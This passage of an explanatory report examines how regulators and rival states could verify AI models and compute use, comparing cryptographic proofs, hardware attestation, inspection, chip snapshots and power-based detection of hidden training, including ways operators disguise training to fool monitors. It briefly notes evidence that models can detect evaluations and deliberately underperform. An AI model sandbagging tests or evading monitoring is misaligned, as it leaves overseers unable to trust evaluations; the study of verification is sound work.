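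An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July makes it harder to tell who regulates the medical service. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), puts the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and lets it inspect them remotely or on site. But this does not cover systems related to certain regulated products, including medical devices. If the medical service counts as a device, a national authority supervises it, and the Act's rules for high-risk systems in such products do not apply until August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A data protection authority would handle the hospital records in either case, so each authority might hold only part of the evidence.

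### State laws in the US

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners and whether they include personal information, so the medical company would find it harder to avoid naming the hospital than under the EU template. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

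Another Californian law, SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it requires them to assess systemic risks and to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". A company and the state could easily disagree about whether a new system prompt counts as one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

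None of the European or US duties described here requires a technical proof or gives one special legal weight. The Illinois audits may create the most demand for such proofs, because an auditor who tests a model in January will want some assurance that the same model is still running when people read the report in July.

### From a test in March to a service in June

The medical regulator wants to rely on its March evaluation when it judges the service that patients are using in June. Its argument has four premises:

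1. The model that the regulator evaluated has the commitment c.
2. The responses that the regulator checked came from the weights behind c.
3. Those responses represent all the responses that patients received.
4. The conditions that affected the evaluation still hold.

If all four conditions are true, the evaluation applies to the service. A zero-knowledge proof of inference establishes only the second. Signed replies from a trusted execution environment (TEE) also establish it if the hardware is secure.

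The first premise needs a registered commitment that the regulator computed or checked during the test. This would take almost no resources, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

Random checks support the third premise, but only for the responses in the company's log. Suppose the company sent a million responses in June and logged 900,000 of them. If 300 randomly chosen entries all pass, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the logged responses are false. But all 100,000 unlogged responses could be false, so the regulator can only be confident that fewer than 11 per cent of all June's responses are false.

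To check for missing entries, the regulator could send 300 questions from undercover accounts and ask the company to find each one in the log it has committed to. If the log leaves out 1 per cent of traffic at random, this gives the same 95 per cent chance of detecting it. A company might instead leave out one kind of traffic, such as every request from a particular clinic's app, so the undercover accounts have to resemble the whole range of real users.

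For the fourth premise, the regulator needs dated records of the system prompt, filters, tools and routing rules, or an attestation that covers them. Compliance with some laws depends on these parts of a service as much as on the weights. Since 2 December 2026 the amended AI Act has banned certain systems that can generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban may not apply if a system has adequate safeguards, so a regulator looking at a service like Grok could not tell whether it is banned just by identifying the image model.

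Other conditions are outside the company's control. Suppose the authorities withdraw a painkiller in May because it damages the liver. In June the medical service still has the same weights, prompt and filter, and still recommends the drug. Every technical check passes, yet the March finding that the service gives sound advice is out of date. Schnabl and colleagues also cite evidence that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations. If the medical model could detect that it was being tested in March, its test results may not reliably predict how it responds to patients.

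The table compares the methods on the points that matter to a regulator. Most of the costs are the developers' own figures for very different models, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Claim established | What can stay secret | Who or what to trust | Cooperation needed | Cost | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests of outputs | The service answers differently from a reference | The weights, in most tests | The source of the reference | None | Cents to about a dollar per audit | Why do the answers differ? |
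| Re-execution with a shared seed | The model and seed would have produced this text, within a tolerance | The weights, if the server is isolated | The server's operator | Weights, seeds and logs | A few cents per 10,000 tokens, plus the facility | How much numerical difference is acceptable? |
| Activation fingerprints | The model could have processed this text | The weights, if a trusted party checks | The party that checks | A fingerprint with each reply | Little extra computing | Did the model write the text? |
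| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The committed weights give this output for this input | The weights | The mathematics and the code | Full | 13 minutes on an A100 for up to 2,048 tokens | Did the regulator test these weights? |
| Opening random paths through the model | The server did not use a very different model | Most weights, until repeated checks expose them | A hash function and an unproved conjecture | Full | Milliseconds for the prover | Did the company fine-tune or compress the model? |
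| Hardware attestation | Particular software and weights ran in a TEE | The weights | The chip maker and anyone with physical access | Full | 1–8% slower if well configured, often 30% or more if not | Has anyone tampered with the machine? |
| Attestable Audits | The model that passed the test wrote this reply | The weights and the test questions | As for hardware attestation | Company and auditor | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the prototype | Was it a good test? |
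| Spot checks of a training transcript | The declared data explain the sampled steps | Everything, except from the checker | The checker | Records from the start of training | Roughly 1–20% extra computing | Did a few undeclared records slip in? |
| Exact re-run of the whole training | The declared data produced these weights | Everything, except from the checker | The checker and the software | Records and reproducible software | At least a second training run | Was the data lawful? |
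| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The committed data produced these weights | The data and the weights | The mathematics and the code | Full, from the start | An estimated 500,000 times the cost of a frontier run | Did the company label its data truthfully? |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | The committed weights get this score | The weights | The mathematics and the choice of test | Full | About 18 hours for 500 short cases | What data trained the model? |
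| Proof that a record is not in the dataset | No exact copy is in the committed list | The rest of the list | A hash function | Full | Very little | Did the company train only on this list? |
| Membership and dataset inference | The model probably trained on a collection | The weights, in most tests | Whoever chose the comparison texts | Usually token probabilities | A few runs of the model | Does a negative result mean anything? |
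| Planted marker | The model trained on the marked data | The weights | Whoever planted the marker | Token probabilities | Very little | Did the company remove the marker first? |

### The case for proofs

Supporters of technical proofs argue that regulators could check companies without obtaining their secrets. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, say that the law calls for companies to open their models to audit, but trade secrets and privacy give them good reasons not to. The researchers propose ZKMLOps, a framework for making zero-knowledge proofs a routine part of an audit.

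In the main example, a bank has to show that its approved model produced certain credit scores. The bank writes down the purpose of the audit, its chosen proof system and that system's weaknesses. It then commits to the model, and the regulator approves a set of test inputs. The software proves that the committed model gave a particular score for one of those inputs, and an auditor can check the proof months later without the bank's help.

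Scaramuzza and colleagues tested ZKMLOps on models much smaller than any chatbot. Proving one result took about 0.6 seconds for a model with 110 parameters and 7.8 seconds for an image model with 3.5 million. But a version of the image model that does a thirtieth of the arithmetic took just as long, because the proof software padded both to the same size. These times are therefore a poor guide to how proving time would grow for a language model with billions of parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs for occasional audits, but prefer trusted execution environments (TEEs) or random sampling for busy services. Proving only one result in 1,000 cut the average time per result for the smallest model from 594 to 1.5 milliseconds.

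The bank's proofs rely on an elliptic curve that a large quantum computer could break. Scaramuzza and colleagues accept this because the bank needs the evidence for only five to ten years, and they don't expect such a computer to exist by then. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 may let someone break the curve sooner than they expected, but the framework allows an auditor to repeat the audit with a hash-based proof.

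In the medical case, the approved inputs would be the regulator's March questions. The company could prove in June that the committed model still gives the same answers to them, while a different model answers patients who ask other questions. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. They suggest closing it by adding hardware attestation, a signed log of every model the company loads, or a chain of hashes covering every prompt and reply.

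Attestable Audits come closer to what the regulator needs, because they tie the audit result to each later reply. Schnabl and colleagues say the system would also catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer putting the wrong version into service. They suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use the same method to prove in court that the car was running the audited model. For the medical service, a signed reply would support the first two premises without the company sharing its weights. The other two premises would still depend on complete logs, configuration records and someone following medical news.

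There is also some political demand for better verification. In November 2026, three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. That capacity could equally consist of cryptographers or inspectors.

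### The case for inspection

So far, the Commission has relied mainly on conversations, documents and the threat of penalties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as a sequence that starts with requests for information and escalates. Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Companies that build on another provider's model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

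These tools would answer much of the June question at modest cost. In a day or two, inspectors at the medical company could hash the weights on its servers, read the routing rules and compare the system prompt with the one from March. They could learn more about the served configuration this way than from any number of proofs of individual replies. If an engineer reported that the company had been sending night-time questions to a cheaper model since May, the inspectors would also know which logs to ask for.

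Penalties make some cheating unprofitable. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the maximum fine under the rules for general-purpose models is €15 million. If the company saved €2 million a year by secretly using a cheaper model, the expected fine would exceed a year's savings once the chance of being caught passed 13 per cent, assuming the Commission imposed the maximum. Random checks would help by raising the chance of being caught.

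The other objection to proofs is that they can make a narrow claim sound like a general endorsement. In the bank's audit, the ZKMLOps workflow returns the word "compliant" if the declared model correctly generated the output. Scaramuzza and colleagues tell auditors to combine this result with other evidence before issuing a certificate. But a hospital manager who saw only "compliant" next to the medical model's name might reasonably conclude that the advice was safe. Schnabl and colleagues cite research by Grollier and colleagues showing that companies can use audits for "fairwashing", or making an unfair system look fair.

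Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about engineered deception. The cars passed official tests for years because their software recognised the test and changed the engine's behaviour. A proof that cars on the road were running the tested software would probably not have exposed this. The proof would have been valid, since the cars used the same software on the road as in the laboratory.

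Inspection also has weaknesses. An inspector sees the servers only on the day of the visit and relies on the company's logs for other days. Many national authorities will struggle to hire people who can read a serving system's code. A regulator that takes a copy of the weights also becomes a target for thieves, and the Commission's rules on confidentiality and security for its experts reduce that risk but don't remove it. Attestation is most useful between visits, when a signature on each reply can replace trust in the company's logs. For the medical service, the sensible order is to register the commitment during the March evaluation, inspect the configuration, and then use attestation or undercover checks to decide when to inspect again.

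Inspection has a much clearer advantage for the hospital records. An exact cryptographic proof of training takes far too much computation, and the public summary doesn't have to name the hospital. But the records had to leave the hospital before anyone could train on them. The hospital may have a log of who exported the files, and the company may have a contract, an invoice or a copy in storage. A data protection authority could ask both for these and compare them. Even if it found nothing, the company might have bought the records through a broker and deleted them after training.

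## What an international agreement would need to verify

A government checking a rival state may not know where all the data centres are, whereas an authority looking for the hospital records at least knows which company to question. The rival also controls the police, the customs service and perhaps the chip makers that an inspector would normally rely on.

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until both have approved its safety tests. The EU AI Act presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk. Even if one state supplies a perfect proof for every training run it declares, those proofs are no evidence about runs it keeps secret. The other state therefore also needs an account of how many chips its rival has, what those chips did, and how much computing time is unexplained.

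### Shavit's proposal

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed collecting the evidence from the chips. Each chip in a large training run holds a slice of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly freeze the chip, copy the slice to storage and record the slice's hash where only the firmware can write. The timing has to be random because a state that knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in other weights just beforehand.

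Inspectors would pick chips at random from an international directory of owners, check their serial numbers and look for tampering. For every hash of model weights they found, the state would have to supply a training transcript that leads to those weights, and the two sides would check it by re-running segments of the training. A snapshot with no matching transcript would point to an undeclared run, so the state could not choose which runs to document.

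The directory depends on governments tracking each chip from the factory to its owner. That is feasible because few factories can make such chips; Shavit counted fewer than two dozen in 2023.

The inspections would be a large but plausible job. Shavit estimated that about 232,000 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of roughly 10²⁵ operations, anywhere in the world, within 30 days of it ending. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes there are ten million chips worldwide, and the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to that total.

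Many chips already in use lack the security features Shavit's plan needs. Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. The plan also has the weaknesses of training transcripts, especially for reinforcement learning.

### Four claims and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four claims. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

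1. The state did the work that it declared.
2. The declared work complied with the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
4. The state has no large undeclared data centres.

Proofs of inference and of training data support only the first claim. Attestable Audits, which tie a safety test to the model in service, help with the second. The third needs compute accounting, and the fourth needs a way to track chips or find buildings. A state that wants to cheat will do so on whichever claim is hardest to check, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it on that claim.

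Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each would ideally cover all four claims, so that if one layer failed, the others could still verify them.

| Layer | What it could supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The state being checked has the chips, and may have made them |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
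| Power meters and other physical sensors, with re-execution | An estimate of total chip use to compare with declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | The state may use a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the state's cooperation | Other countries cannot easily check it |

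The first layer gives the clearest view of the work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for it. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, but sensors and some network taps can be added to existing machines.

The last three layers need no new technology, and they are the most likely to reveal a hidden site, because people have to build it, supply its power and install its chips. Large models have also needed many developers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that the state regularly send all relevant employees to a building the verifier controls. Each visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. The layer that relies on informants will weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering,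 because a secret project will need fewer people.

### The hours left over

If a declared site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, it must account for 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work that the verifier has checked accounts for 6.9 million, then 300,000 chip-hours, or about 4 per cent, remain unaccounted for.

Whether a forbidden run would fit depends on how fast the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them. Suppose each chip is an H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and the software achieves 40 per cent of that. The sizes of the three older models come from Shavit.

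| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours needed | Fits in 300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 218,000 | Yes |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10²³ | 400,000 | No |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | No |
| A run at the agreed limit | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | No |

The forbidden run would need about 23 times the leftover computing time at one site. The leftover time at 24 such sites would be enough if the state could link them, and so would one site's leftover time over two years. The accounting therefore has to cover all of the state's sites together over a long period.

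The figure of 6.9 million is also less solid than it looks. The verifier can count the hours for which the chips were switched on, but has to estimate how many of those hours the declared work needed. One method that Baker and colleagues describe uses this formula:

```
                            declared operations
hours explained  =  ─────────────────────────────────────
                     peak operations per hour × efficiency
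```

If the state's engineers secretly reached 50 per cent efficiency instead of 40, the declared work took only 5.52 million chip-hours. That leaves 1.68 million chip-hours unexplained, enough to train PaLM at that efficiency. To catch this, the verifier has to assume that the state's software is very efficient. An honest state with mediocre engineers would then be unable to explain all its hours, and Baker and colleagues suggest offering it technical help. A dishonest state could also inflate its declared hours by reporting the same job twice or adding pointless calculations to its programs, so the verifier has to look for both.

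Better algorithms let a state train more capable models in the leftover chip time. Suppose that each year they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 3 × 10²³, or 217,000 chip-hours, which would fit in the leftover time. Training it would then break the agreement only if the two states had lowered the limit, and a lower limit requires a more precise account. Baker and colleagues accept that verification cannot hold back a particular ability indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the most advanced models while countries prepare defences.

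Fine-tuning is a problem from the first day. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training. For a model at the limit, that is under 70,000 chip-hours, so the remainder could be enough for four such jobs.

Snapshots like those in Shavit's plan would help the verifier find out how the missing hours were used. A hidden run that used all 300,000 would occupy about 417 chips all month. If each chip logged a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 per cent of those chips would hold evidence, and inspecting 57 chips chosen at random from the 10,000 would give a 90 per cent chance of finding some. Without snapshots, the verifier could ask for an explanation, then inspect the site more closely and, in an extreme case, demand that the state switch the chips off during an investigation.

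### Clusters that run only inference

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) discusses a proposed agreement that would restrict large training runs but allow inference, and notes that the verifier would need to tell the two apart. The verifier therefore couldn't simplify the account by ignoring sites that the state set aside for inference.

One way to distinguish training from inference is to measure a site's power use. During training, the chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no such steady rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in simulated readings from a meter on a site's power supply. Using five-minute recordings, they detected at least 96 per cent of training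 runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, as long as the operator did not try to hide the training.

The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work drastically between training steps. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent.

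These figures do not apply to the 300,000 leftover chip-hours. In the simulations, the main job took 90 per cent of the peak power, and even the site classed as running inference had small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. A hidden run using 4 per cent of a site would look much like that background.

Sensors closer to the chips can pick out smaller jobs. Kimpson and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2026. In one, a current probe on the cables of a single GPU separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. In the second, a method based on the chip's own readings reached 98.2 per cent, but fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current drawn by an H200 GPU, including during training hidden inside declared inference.

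Reinforcement learning undermines the distinction between training and inference. Suppose a state is training a model to find flaws in software, with one cluster generating the attempts and a second adjusting the weights. Generating the attempts might take 90 per cent of the computing, yet the first cluster would never perform a training step. Its power use would not show the pattern typical of training, and the state could supply a valid proof of inference for every attempt. Baker and colleagues consider the split between training and inference too coarse to verify most rules, partly because models now write so much training data. A better rule would count the attempts towards the training limit wherever the state generated them, but the verifier would then need to know how the outputs were used.

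Network limits make some kinds of cheating slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a group could still send out 50,000 tokens a second at 200 bytes per token. But to train a model with 100 billion parameters jointly, the groups would have to exchange updates of about 200 gigabytes, which would take five and a half hours each time.

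That barrier is getting lower. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, which would cut the exchange to a little over three minutes. The barrier hardly affects reinforcement learning, because the group sends out its attempts as ordinary text. The group needs a fresh copy of the weights from time to time, but it could receive four a day even at the slow speed. A single group could also fine-tune a model on its own, since 128 chips provide about 92,000 chip-hours a month.

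Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, instead propose recording everything that enters or leaves a site. A device on each outside connection would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier. It would also rewrite each message's timing and spare fields, where the state could otherwise hide information. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and demand that the state supply the data behind them so that the computation could be rerun.

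This does not prevent hidden work inside the site, but it makes the results hard to use. If the state secretly trained a model there, it would have to send the weights out over a monitored connection or keep the model inside and have it answer requests. Rerunning those requests on the declared model would probably reveal that a different model had answered them. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

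Re-execution cannot establish what a correctly reported output was used for. A checker might notice that the model attempted the same programming problem hundreds of times, which is typical of reinforcement learning, but the state could reword the problem each time. The second cluster, where the weights change, may be easier to detect if the verifier knows it exists.

### Facilities that both sides can trust

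The re-execution has to happen on a machine that both sides trust, because the state will not send its weights to a rival and the rival will not accept results from a machine that the state controls. Shavit proposed using a small cluster disconnected from all networks for this.

Baker and colleagues describe how two hostile parties might share a computing facility for compliance tests. The verifier supplies the chips and guards them against tampering. The state being inspected guards the space around them, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and controls how much information goes out. If the only output is "compliant" or "not compliant", each test can leak at most one bit. But investigators usually want to follow up an odd result, and every detail they see is a possible leak. One suggestion is to use an AI system as the auditor and wipe its memory afterwards.

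Choosing chips for the re-runs is also difficult, because an exact re-run may require the same type of chip that the state uses, and a state that makes its own chips could have built in a back door. Simulating the chip on trusted hardware would avoid this risk, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that it could multiply the cost by about 10,000. The device designed by Cankaya and colleagues avoids the problem at the recording stage, because each side can watch the other's equipment through passive optical splitters without having to trust a shared processor. The re-runs would still need a trusted facility.

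### How long the preparations would take

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Most of the other methods would take years of research, and the report calls mutually trusted computing facilities "a tall order". It estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

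Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they warn that states could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. They give no overall date for that progress.

Ansari, writing in April 2026, is more pessimistic. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms in the survey, the ones a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and proofs of training, are among the least developed. Ansari expects them to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for new chips to spread. By then it may be too late to require them, because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could fade between 2032 and 2036.

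Much of the disagreement arises because the sources count different things as ready. Ansari's timetable is for new chips, while the shorter one in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for an addition to old ones. Both treat physical inspection as possible now. Some of Ansari's evidence is out of date, including the point that protected GPUs cannot yet work together. The survey found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Kimpson and colleagues published some in October, but only for simulated data.

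More research will not remove the political objections. A chip that reports to foreign inspectors could reveal a state's military work, and a chip that the inspectors could switch off would give them power over the state's economy. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, so states would have to decide how much of each to give up.

Practical trials have been modest so far. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests on protected hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot concerned the second of the four claims and involved a company that was willing to cooperate.

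Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Checks starting in 2027 could use site visits, chip counts, interviews and simple power meters. They could make a large secret training run at a known site risky to attempt, but they could not rule out an undiscovered data centre or fine-tuning in leftover computing time.
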